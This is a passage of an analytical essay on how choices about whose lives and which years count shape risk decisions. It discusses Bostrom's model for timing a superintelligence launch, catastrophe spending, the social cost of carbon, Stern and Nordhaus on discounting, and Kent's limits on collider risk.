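People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He models this by raising the number of years to a power, for which health economists' estimates suggest about 0.74. Someone with this utility function would take the coin toss only if winning multiplied their remaining life by about 2.6. (The curvature in Jones's growth models concerned consumption, not years of life.)

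The table gives the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching, calculated from Bostrom's formulas.

| Assumptions | Life after success is as good as now | Life after success is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97% | 99% |
| 1,400 years, power of 0.74 | 93% | 96% |
| 1,400 years, 3% time preference | 44% | 72% |
| 1,400 years, 3% time preference, power of 0.74 | 35% | 61% |
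| 60 years, all counted equally | 33% | 67% |

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If that were the risk of launching now, existing people would gain on the first row, with an expected 700 years of life instead of 40. With a 3% time preference, they would lose unless life also became better. However, Irving's estimate covers the whole development of such systems, while the formula requires the risk of launching on a particular date.

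Including time preference and curvature brings people's preferences into a standard meant to measure what is good for them. Someone who considers impatience a mistake should leave it out, however common it is. That choice alone moves the limit from 97% to 44%.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Suppose safety research removes a fixed fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. After *t* years, an initial risk *p*₀ falls to *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). A person's life expectancy is the years she can expect to live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by both the probability that she survives until the launch and the probability that it succeeds.

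Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety exceeds the loss from people dying in the meantime. Setting the two equal gives the risk at which existing people should stop waiting:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the initial risk is already below *p*\*, they should launch at once. Otherwise the best wait is ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)/*r* years.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | Risk left after waiting |
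|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | No wait |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest waits are best when safety progress is moderate, because slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting and fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. At 1% progress, launching immediately is best for existing people even at 50% risk, because they would die faster than the risk fell.

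Time preference usually lengthens the wait. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, a 3% rate of time preference raises the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after success would be ten times as good, an impatient person also dislikes waiting for it. With 10% progress, immediate launch is then best at risks up to 19% without time preference and up to 32% with it. Making that life even better raises the limit only slightly. Even if it were infinitely good, immediate launch would be best only at risks below 34%, because waiting improves the chance of getting it.

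Safety progress will probably be uneven. Bostrom expects it to be fastest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the pause sooner. This strategy depends on a burst of progress that nobody has yet observed, and on a developer being willing to stop when its rivals may be only months behind.

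Testing could allow the launch date to depend on evidence instead of being fixed in advance. In Bostrom's model, the true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%, and a system with risk *r* fails a test with probability *r*. A single test at the start would lower the average estimate to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. Existing people could then launch sooner after a pass and wait longer after a failure.

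### The same year of delay under both standards

Suppose the risk is 20% today. Launching now gives existing people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. If they wait a year, they live for about one more year first, but one in 40 of them dies before the launch. For the wait to break even, the probability of success *s* must satisfy

1 + (39/40) × 1,400 × *s* = 1,120,

so *s* must be about 82%. The year of delay pays only if it cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points.

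On the 2003 total view, a year is a billionth of the future. With an 80% chance of getting that future, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.8 parts in a billion. For the delay to benefit existing people, the reduction must be about 25 million times as large. These figures are calculated from very simplified models, and Bostrom does not make the comparison himself.

Under the total view, such a small reduction in AI risk justifies delay partly because the 2003 calculation treats waiting as safe. If other dangers could destroy humanity during the delay, and superintelligence would remove them, the delay must reduce AI risk by more to be worthwhile. Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, 1 in 10,000 per century, raises the required reduction a thousandfold. The table assumes that research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year.

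| Who counts, and what is at stake | Cut in risk that repays a year's delay | Best wait from 20% | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, 1,400 years after success | 1 in 50 | 8 months | 19% |
| Existing people, 60 years after success | 1 in 300 | 11 years | 6% |
| Total view, other risks of 5% per century | 1 in 2,400 | 35 years | 0.5% |
| Total view, natural risks only | 1 in 1.25 million | 94 years | 1 in 105,000 |
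| Total view, no other risks | 1 in 1.25 billion | 160 years | 1 in 105 million |

The order of the rows doesn't depend on whether safety research keeps removing a tenth of the risk every year for 160 years. Nobody should expect it to, and once progress stopped, a total utilitarian would have no reason to wait either. With non-AI risks of 5% a century, a total utilitarian would still accept a year's delay for about a fiftieth of the safety gain that would make it worthwhile for existing people.

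### Different people, different dates

Existing people have an average of 40 years left, but those with more or less time than that can have strongly conflicting interests in the launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and each person's yearly risk of death is constant. Someone with ten years left does best with a launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years left does best with a launch in almost thirteen years. If the world waits the 9.4 years that suit the average person, the person with ten years left has only a 39% chance of living until the launch.

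People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain. More cautious people should want to wait longer, even if they have the same prospects as others. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as *prioritarians* do, would make the best launch date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor usually gain from an earlier launch.

That conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. On a view Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the most to lose, and the best date would be later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable today because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year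 of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it cannot measure how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

All these dates concern people's *prudential interests*, meaning what would make their own lives go best. Bostrom separates these from their stated preferences. An early launch might be in an 80-year-old's interest, but she might still oppose it because she loves her grandson, cares about future generations or thinks the risk is higher. Other people might want an early launch for glory or profit, misjudge their interests or say what they think others want to hear. A poll showing that most old people oppose superintelligence would therefore not refute his claim about their interests, though it would matter a great deal to an adviser using a preference standard.

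### Objections to the person-affecting verdict

In a note, Bostrom says his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Critics point out that a 97% chance that everyone dies, with a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, gives each person an expected 42 years. So does the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% of people if the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The simple model favours both over 40 years, yet killing 7.8 billion people to extend the lives of 240 million would be monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations also has a reason to think the first case is worse, since the second always leaves survivors who can have descendants.

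Bostrom has answered that the simple model only identifies when launching raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. He adds that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the second gamble produces extremely unequal outcomes. That inequality gives an egalitarian some reason to prefer the first gamble, but only because everyone would probably die in it and so end up equal. The distinction between killing and allowing is weaker for whoever launches the system, since that person knowingly exposes everyone else to the risk.

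The model also treats death as the worst result. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment. But survival could be worse than death, and if failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the 97% limit would fall to 49%.

Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives may roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents'. Concern for descendants who do not yet exist has no such counterweight, so even a little of it can delay the launch substantially. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, existing people get the highest life expectancy, 774 years, by launching after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%. If they would give up a tenth of that expectancy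 for later generations, they could wait almost 22 years and halve the risk to 16%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom also objects that the analysis leaves out his concern for future generations. He thinks most people would be appalled at the idea of accepting a substantial chance of extinction in exchange for a 1,000-year life. Overriding them in the name of their true interests would be paternalism. He argues that building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. These points count against acting on Bostrom's calculation without asking people first, though they do not show that he has miscalculated anyone's interests.

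Counting only existing people also ignores how good later lives will be. Suppose a hurried launch would leave the people of 2200 with lives barely worth living, whereas a later launch would lead to different people with wonderful lives. The hurried launch need not make anyone alive now worse off, and the people of 2200 would not otherwise have existed, so on this standard it need not be the worse choice. This is the *non-identity problem*, which, according to *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, has long been considered the most serious objection to person-affecting views. Some philosophers now accept this uncomfortable conclusion. Others have devised wider versions of the view that avoid it, but Bostrom's models use the narrow kind.

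Haggstrom worries most about policymakers taking the paper literally. He calls its restriction to existing people a deniability clause, which lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy that readers draw from the paper. Some press coverage supports the worry. *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, said that developing superintelligence could be rational at up to a 97% risk of extinction, but also noted that Bostrom does not recommend an immediate launch.

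Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. In reply to critics, he said he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct. He considers it one possible part of a fuller ethical view, worth studying separately, as his earlier papers did with the impersonal stance. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but it also means that the abstract's claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting" holds only for someone who has decided that only existing people count.

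## Which losses and which years governments count

Bostrom states whom he is counting. Governments have to make the same choice when they regulate pollution or approve an experiment, but they often make it implicitly by setting a parameter, such as the monetary value of a death or the annual discount rate. Changing the parameter can change which risks look serious, even when no one has learned anything new about the dangers.

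### What people would pay to avoid a small risk

Many governments use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's costs and benefits in money. To include deaths, an agency must price them, usually starting from people's *willingness to pay*, the most they would give up to reduce a risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $7 million the *value of a statistical life*. Nobody would agree to die for this sum. It applies only to small risks, because few people who would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk could pay $3.5 million to remove a 50% one.

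Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that US agencies mostly infer the value of a statistical life from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

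US agencies value a reduction in risk by what people will pay for it, but they apply one average to everybody, so their standard is not purely one of preference. Rich people will pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk, so an agency that followed preferences strictly would spend more on protecting the rich. Using one average is an ethical choice, and probably a good one.

Shulman and Thornley use this ordinary method to ask what the United States should spend on preventing a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. The table sets out their calculation.

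| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe in 100 years | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 17% |
| Chance in one decade, if constant | 1 − 0.83^(1/10) | 1.85% |
| An American's chance of dying in one this decade | 1.85% × 5/9, less a little for people who die of something else first | About 1% |
| American lives saved by cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
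| Value at $7 million each | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The fraction 5/9 appears because they expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035.

The costs they count are a decade of vaccine research, better laboratory safety, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, arms-control work and AI safety research. These total about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. The programme therefore passes the test, even with the lowest value of life in the official range and the highest discount rate. It also passes if only Americans alive today count, since they would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion. The programme costs about $1,200 per American over ten years and brings a benefit worth nearly $2,000.

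The weakest step is the cut of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley support only by saying that the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. The programme needs a cut of only about 0.06 points to break even, which is 3% of the risk they estimate for the decade. But if Ord's estimates were ten times too high, it would have to remove a third of the risk to break even.

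Shulman and Thornley attribute more than half of the estimated risk to AI but give it only about 3% of the spending, while pandemic measures get about 94%. A sceptic about AI risk could therefore still support most of the programme. They point out that the pandemic measures can be justified without counting the risk of a global catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost.

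### Why the total view asks too much of a democracy

The calculation leaves out foreigners. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide, worth about $18 trillion at $7 million each with the same discounting. The calculation also leaves out people who will never be born if humanity dies out. The total view includes them. Using Bostrom's smallest estimate of their number, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $700 trillion, or more than twenty years of US national output.

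Shulman and Thornley warn against mixing the two methods in this way. If governments funded everything that passed such a test, most citizens would find the spending unacceptable. A state guided only by the total view could pay scientists large salaries to avoid slightly dangerous research, and build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley say the argument overshoots because no democratic government could keep such a policy going.

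They also think a government would gain little extra safety by going so far, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures tend to duplicate earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's potential, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever is added second removes only a quarter of a point.

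Refuges for rebuilding civilisation are an exception, since they would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year. The US Justice Department set a precedent in disability law when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Under this approach, as under any preference standard, how well future people are protected depends on how much living people care about them.

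Ord has replied that concern for future generations need not lead governments to spend too much. Someone can think that people matter equally whenever they live and still hold that there are limits to the sacrifices a state may demand, just as many people think foreigners matter equally without concluding that a government should impoverish its citizens to help them. Other people think extinction is especially bad because it would break a chain of generations reaching back into the past, and this belief doesn't commit them to unlimited spending either. Uncertainty about which ethical theory is correct may also lead both groups to ask for less. Ord himself proposed raising spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from under 0.001% of world output, with 1% as a possible longer-term target.

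Thornley accepted that some arguments for protecting the future don't demand too much, but objected that they give a finance ministry no threshold for how much a measure must reduce risk per billion dollars to deserve funding. He also noted that the $400 billion covers a decade. By Ord's reckoning, that is about 0.2% of US output a year, a fifth of the share in his longer-term target.

Ord is right that the total view is a theory of how good outcomes are, and that what a state may force its citizens to give up is a separate question. The overshoot is therefore a reason not to let the total view alone set budgets, but it isn't evidence that extinction is less bad than the total view implies. Still, anyone who adds a limit on sacrifice has to say where it lies, and willingness to pay at least provides a number for that limit.

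### Damage at home and abroad

Shulman and Thornley leave foreigners out to show that their case doesn't depend on counting them. In climate policy, the US government has changed its position on whether to count harm to foreigners. The *social cost of carbon* is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, including lost harvests, illness and flooding. Agencies have used it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost.

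Under President Obama, a group of federal agencies counted damage anywhere in the world. In 2017, the first Trump administration disbanded the group, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced new estimates that counted only damage to the United States. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, compared the two approaches for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The estimate was $50 for worldwide damage and $7 for domestic damage. Both figures came from the same models with a 3% discount rate, so the sevenfold difference comes from ignoring harm abroad.

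The administration also raised the range of discount rates from 2.5–5% to 3–7%. According to Senator Whitehouse's office (2020), the two changes together lowered the figure in one EPA analysis from $45 to as little as $1.

The Biden administration went back to counting worldwide damage, at first with an interim figure of $51. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) then replaced that figure with three estimates, one for each discount rate. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists them as $120, $190 and $340. The central estimate of $190 is 27 times the domestic figure of $7, but counting damage outside the United States explains only part of the difference. The table separates the changes, using the interim series' estimate of $76 at a 2.5% discount rate.

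| Damage counted and method | Discount rate | Cost of one ton emitted in 2020 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, 2017 | 3% | $7 | |
| Worldwide, same models | 3% | $50 | × 7 |
| Worldwide, 2021 interim | 2.5% | $76 | × 1.5 |
| Worldwide, EPA's 2023 method | 2.5% | $120 | × 1.6 |
| Worldwide, EPA's 2023 method | 2% | $190 | × 1.6 |
| Worldwide, EPA's 2023 method | 1.5% | $340 | × 1.8 |

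(The first two rows are in 2018 dollars and the others in 2020 dollars, which makes little difference.)

Only the step from $76 to $120 mainly reflects new research on the climate and the economy. Even that step is partly due to discounting, because EPA's new rates fall over time, so the "2.5%" is lower for distant years. The largest step by far depends on whether the government counts damage abroad, such as from a flood in Bangladesh.

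A government may have good reasons to favour its own citizens, but Parfit's objection to moving a lethal weapons test abroad also applies to emissions. Emissions harm foreigners, and harming them is harder to defend than failing to help them.

Even a country that cares only about itself has a reason to use the worldwide figure. Suppose every ton emitted does $7 of damage in each of seven similar countries. If each country counts only its own losses, it will make only the cuts that cost less than $7 a ton, but all seven would be better off if they all made every cut costing less than $49. This works only if other countries respond in kind. According to GAO, the National Academies of Sciences, advising the government on its method, concluded that a proper estimate of US damage would have to include other countries' reactions to American cuts, as well as effects such as migration from countries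 that climate change destabilises. The $7 figure may therefore be too low even for someone who cares only about Americans.

The second Trump administration has mostly stopped putting a dollar value on the damage from greenhouse gas emissions. In May 2025, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office issued a memo, Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. Under the memo, agencies should consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires, and count only domestic effects unless the law demands more. Even where courts require them to estimate the quantity of emissions, they should not put a dollar value on the damage. In the few cases where they must, they should follow the 2003 guidelines, which use discount rates of 3% and 7%. The memo was still on the White House list of current guidance in July 2026.

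Clark's reason is that the estimates are too uncertain. But an agency that prices a rule's costs but not the emissions it prevents values those emissions at zero. His list of uncertainties also includes the choice of discount rate, alongside population growth and technological progress. Better evidence could narrow the uncertainty about population, but it could not establish how much weight people in 2150 deserve. The economist Michael Greenstone told the journalist Lisa Friedman that under the new guidance "feelings, not facts" would guide federal policy. He is right that dropping the number doesn't remove the judgement, though the number reflected ethical judgements as well as facts.

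In February 2026, EPA went further and repealed its 2009 *endangerment finding*, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Its climate rules depended on that finding. According to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicles for the sake of the global climate, and that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the climate before 2100.

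The second ground depends on how one measures harm. A small share of a very large harm can still be large. A billion tons of carbon dioxide would hardly change the world's temperature, but it would do $190 billion of damage by EPA's 2023 central estimate and $7 billion by the domestic estimate.

Health and environmental groups sued within a week, according to Fair Observer's *Repealing the Endangerment Finding*. As of mid-August, the court had not yet scheduled arguments on the merits, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation. In September, whether the courts would accept a complete retreat was still an open question, according to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*. The law on pricing emissions is also unsettled. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled that the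 vehicle-safety agency had acted arbitrarily by giving carbon reductions no monetary value, but according to Clark's memo, no Supreme Court decision requires one. If the repeal survives, a later administration that wanted to count worldwide damage again might have few rules left to apply the figure to.

### A dollar and a death a century from now

Most damage from today's emissions lies decades or centuries ahead, so the discount rate matters a great deal. Economists often build that rate from the *Ramsey formula*:

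*r* = δ + γ*g*.

Here *r* is the yearly rate at which an extra dollar loses value, δ is pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's models. The term γ*g* is the part of *r* that arises because an extra dollar does less good as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century, and an extra dollar will then do about a seventh as much good as it does now if γ = 1, or about a fiftieth if γ = 2.

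In *The Economics of Climate Change* (2006), a review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern chose δ on ethical grounds. He saw no good reason to count people less because they are born later, so he allowed only for the chance that they won't exist, which he set at 0.1% a year. With γ at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. He concluded that the world should cut emissions quickly and deeply.

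William Nordhaus objected in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that Stern's discount rate was far below what people earn on their investments. He set δ at 1.5% and γ at 2 to match those returns, which gives a rate of 5.5% at 2% growth. He recommended a gradual start with tighter limits later. Stern estimated the damage from one ton of carbon dioxide at roughly $85, and Nordhaus estimated it at roughly $8.

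The table shows how much it is worth paying today to prevent $1 trillion of climate damage a century from now. It starts with Stern's assumptions and changes them one at a time until they match Nordhaus's.

| | δ | γ | *g* | Discount rate | Worth paying today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| With Nordhaus's time preference | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
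| With his curvature too | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

The same damage is 53 times as serious on Stern's assumptions as on Nordhaus's. Pure time preference, the most famous part of their dispute, accounts for a factor of about four. Curvature accounts for another factor of three and a half, and it is also an ethical question if it determines how much a rich generation's gains should count against a poor generation's. The remaining factor of nearly four comes from different forecasts of economic growth, a disagreement that evidence can help resolve.

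Nordhaus has a serious argument for using market returns. If investments earn 5.5% a year, $1 billion invested today becomes $211 billion in a century. A climate measure that costs $1 billion and prevents $100 billion of damage would then leave our descendants worse off than the investment would. But this is true only if somebody makes the investment, leaves it alone for a hundred years and pays the proceeds to the people climate change harms. Without such a fund, the comparison doesn't show that the measure is a poor way to help them.

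Market returns also reflect how living savers provide for themselves and their heirs, so using them as an ethical weight treats a fact about preferences as a claim about what later people deserve. GAO explains that the 3% rate in the US government's 2003 guidelines comes from the return that savers earned on government debt, and the 7% rate from the return on private capital. But the guidelines state that future citizens cannot take part in choices that affect them, and they allow agencies to show results at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

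Stern's approach also has a difficulty, which the economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out. In a simple economy where capital earns 4% a year and nothing else drives growth, Stern's values of δ and γ imply that people should save 97.5% of their income for later generations. Nobody thinks the present generation should live on the remaining 2.5%. But raising γ to 2 lowers the saving rate to about 49% without giving people less weight for being born later, so the absurd result is not a strong reason to raise δ.

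When the loss is a death, the two economists are much closer than in the table. Being rich reduces the good an extra dollar does a person, but it doesn't make her death less bad. If we count each life equally apart from its date, only δ should reduce the weight of a future death. A death a century from now then counts for 90% of a death today at Stern's δ and 23% at Nordhaus's, a fourfold difference instead of a 53-fold one. A government can get the same result in money by letting the value of a statistical life rise as people get richer. If it keeps that value fixed and discounts at 7%, a death in a century counts for about 1/870 of a death today, and most of that reduction comes from reasons for discounting that apply to dollars but not to deaths.

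Stern's 0.1% also implies a chance of nearly 10% that humanity will die out within a century. His formula holds that risk fixed, which may be reasonable for judging a sea wall, but it means the formula cannot be used to value reducing the risk. If later people count fully, as Stern holds, reducing it might well be more important than building the sea wall.

### How small a chance of destroying the Earth is small enough?

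In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it might destroy the planet. In one speculative scenario, smashing gold nuclei together could create a "killer strangelet", a particle of an unknown kind of matter that would turn everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or converting stars at a noticeable rate.

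A group led by Arnon Dar used evidence from the stars to calculate that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. They called this a "safe and stringent" limit. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked how they could know the chance was small enough.

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the 1-in-50-million limit by the 6 billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, however valuable the physics. A 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, unless we think large disasters matter less per victim than small ones. The other group, led by Wit Busza, based its limit on the Moon's survival. Its most cautious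 assumptions gave a limit of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths.

These are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent accepts that the true risk may well be zero. He argues that the limits alone could not show the collider to be safe, although both groups had originally claimed that they did. Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If each ten-year run carried a 1 in 50 million chance of disaster, the Earth would probably not survive the 50 million runs in that period. Busza's group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they withdrew such claims, refined their calculations and relied on the theoretical arguments.

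Kent then looked for a limit that would match existing policy. British guidelines for nuclear waste set a target of less than one in a million a year for the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people, typically a small group. If an accident would kill about five of them, this target allows about five expected deaths per million years. An experiment that could kill 6 billion people would keep expected deaths that low only if its yearly chance of killing them were no more than about 10⁻¹⁵. Dar's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is two million times too high by this standard.

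The same guidelines required that people at any future time have at least as much protection as people now. Kent therefore also counted future lives, using a calculation like Bostrom's but assuming 10 billion people alive at any one time. By this calculation, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, 10 million times the number alive at once, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year.

| What the limit must achieve | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
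|---|---|
| Fewer than one expected death from the whole experiment | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in total |
| The same expected deaths as the nuclear-waste guidelines allow | 10⁻¹⁵ a year |
| The same, counting future lives | 10⁻²² a year |

The comparison with nuclear waste is less decisive than it looks, because the guidelines limit the risk to each exposed person. Even if the risk were as high as Dar's limit, nobody faced more than a 1-in-500-million chance of death a year, which is 1/500 of what the guideline allows. The collider fails the guideline only if we add up the risks to different people, which Kent does and a contractualist might refuse to do. Kent's comparison with 120 certain deaths is the better argument because it doesn't depend on the guidelines.

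One objection Kent discusses is that he counts the experiment's possible harms and ignores its benefits. He answers that people who would refuse to accept 120 certain deaths have already taken the benefits into account. But he concedes that the objection is stronger against his strictest limits. Physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves an enormous number of lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Counting future lives strengthens this objection, because it adds to the lives such a discovery could save as well as to those a catastrophe would end.

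It may also be impossible to show that an experiment meets a limit of 10⁻²², because the chance that physicists have made a mistake in the safety argument is surely greater than that. Kent replies that it would be premature to give up before anyone has seriously tried to lower the upper bounds on the risk, and that more research before the collider opened could almost certainly have lowered them.

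Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent finds this unconvincing, since an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would not be acceptable just because everyone now alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years. Dar's limit is in any case about twice what the test allows.

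Kent thinks future lives should count fully, but also that policy should follow the majority's view on this. These views may conflict, because most people in the survey by Schubert and colleagues did not at first find extinction uniquely bad. If policy followed their first answers, the case for a limit of 10⁻²² would no longer hold, and the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would remain.

The physicists mistakenly presented an ethical choice as a technical input. They were experts on how often cosmic rays strike the Moon, but whether an experiment is safe also depends on how many expected deaths are acceptable and whose deaths count. One way to detect this mistake is to ask what could show that a number is wrong. A measurement could correct the rate of cosmic-ray collisions or a forecast of economic growth, but only an argument about what people deserve could correct the weight given to a foreigner or to someone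 born in 2150. Kent recommended that society agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment help assess it.

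## Producing a ranking when the standard is disputed

Governments have to divide their budgets before anyone has settled what future people or foreigners are owed. Suppose a minister asks an adviser to rank three invented dangers over the coming century:

- Hazard A, a famine, has a 10% chance of killing 100 million people.
- Hazard B, a nuclear war, has a 0.2% chance of killing 4 billion people.
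- Hazard C, an engineered plague, has a 0.05% chance of killing all 8 billion.

Humanity would recover fully from either the famine or the war. The minister's country has 50 million citizens. None of them live where the famine would strike, but the war would kill half of them. The table gives the expected number of lives lost.

| Who counts | A: famine | B: war | C: plague | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
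| Everyone alive today | 10 million | 8 million | 4 million | A, B, C |
| The country's citizens alive today | 0 | 50,000 | 25,000 | B, C, A |
| Everyone alive today and 10¹⁶ future people | 10 million | 8 million | 5 trillion | C, A, B |

The last row uses Bostrom's estimate of how many more lives the Earth could support. Each hazard comes first in one row, although the probabilities and death tolls are the same in all three. The minister would learn more from the three rows if the adviser also told him how far each standard can change before its ranking changes.

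### Where the order changes

Suppose *F* future people would never exist if the plague killed everyone. If we count them fully, the plague's expected loss is 0.0005 × (8 billion + *F*). This equals the war's 8 million when *F* is 8 billion, and the famine's 10 million when *F* is 12 billion. At roughly the present rate of 130 million births a year, 12 billion people would be born in about 92 years. The plague therefore ranks first for anyone who fully counts the next century's births, regardless of how much weight they give to later generations.

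If all 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the plague ranks above the famine once each future life counts for more than 1.2 millionths of a present life (12 billion ÷ 10¹⁶). Few people who give future lives any weight would give them so little.

With pure time preference at a constant rate ρ, 130 million births a year for ever count as much as 130 million ÷ ρ births today. That comes to 12 billion when ρ is about 1.1% a year, between the rates Stern and Nordhaus used for climate policy. At Stern's 0.1%, the plague's expected loss is 69 million lives, nearly seven times the famine's. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, it is 8.3 million, which ranks the plague below the famine and just above the war.

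These figures treat a death and a missing birth as equal losses. If each victim loses 40 years of life and each unborn person loses 80, the plague starts to rank above the famine at 6 billion future people, and the critical discount rate rises to about 2.2%. The plague then ranks first at both Stern's and Nordhaus's rates. An adviser who reports only the 1.1% critical rate has chosen for the minister to count lives rather than years of life.

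| Starting point | What changes | Effect on first place | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | Future people who count fully | Plague replaces famine | 12 billion |
| Everyone alive today | Weight of each of 10¹⁶ future lives | Plague replaces famine | 1.2 in a million |
| Everyone alive today, and 130 million births a year | Rate of time preference | Plague replaces famine | Below 1.1% a year |
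| Living citizens only | Weight of a foreigner's death | Famine replaces war | 1/41 of a citizen's |
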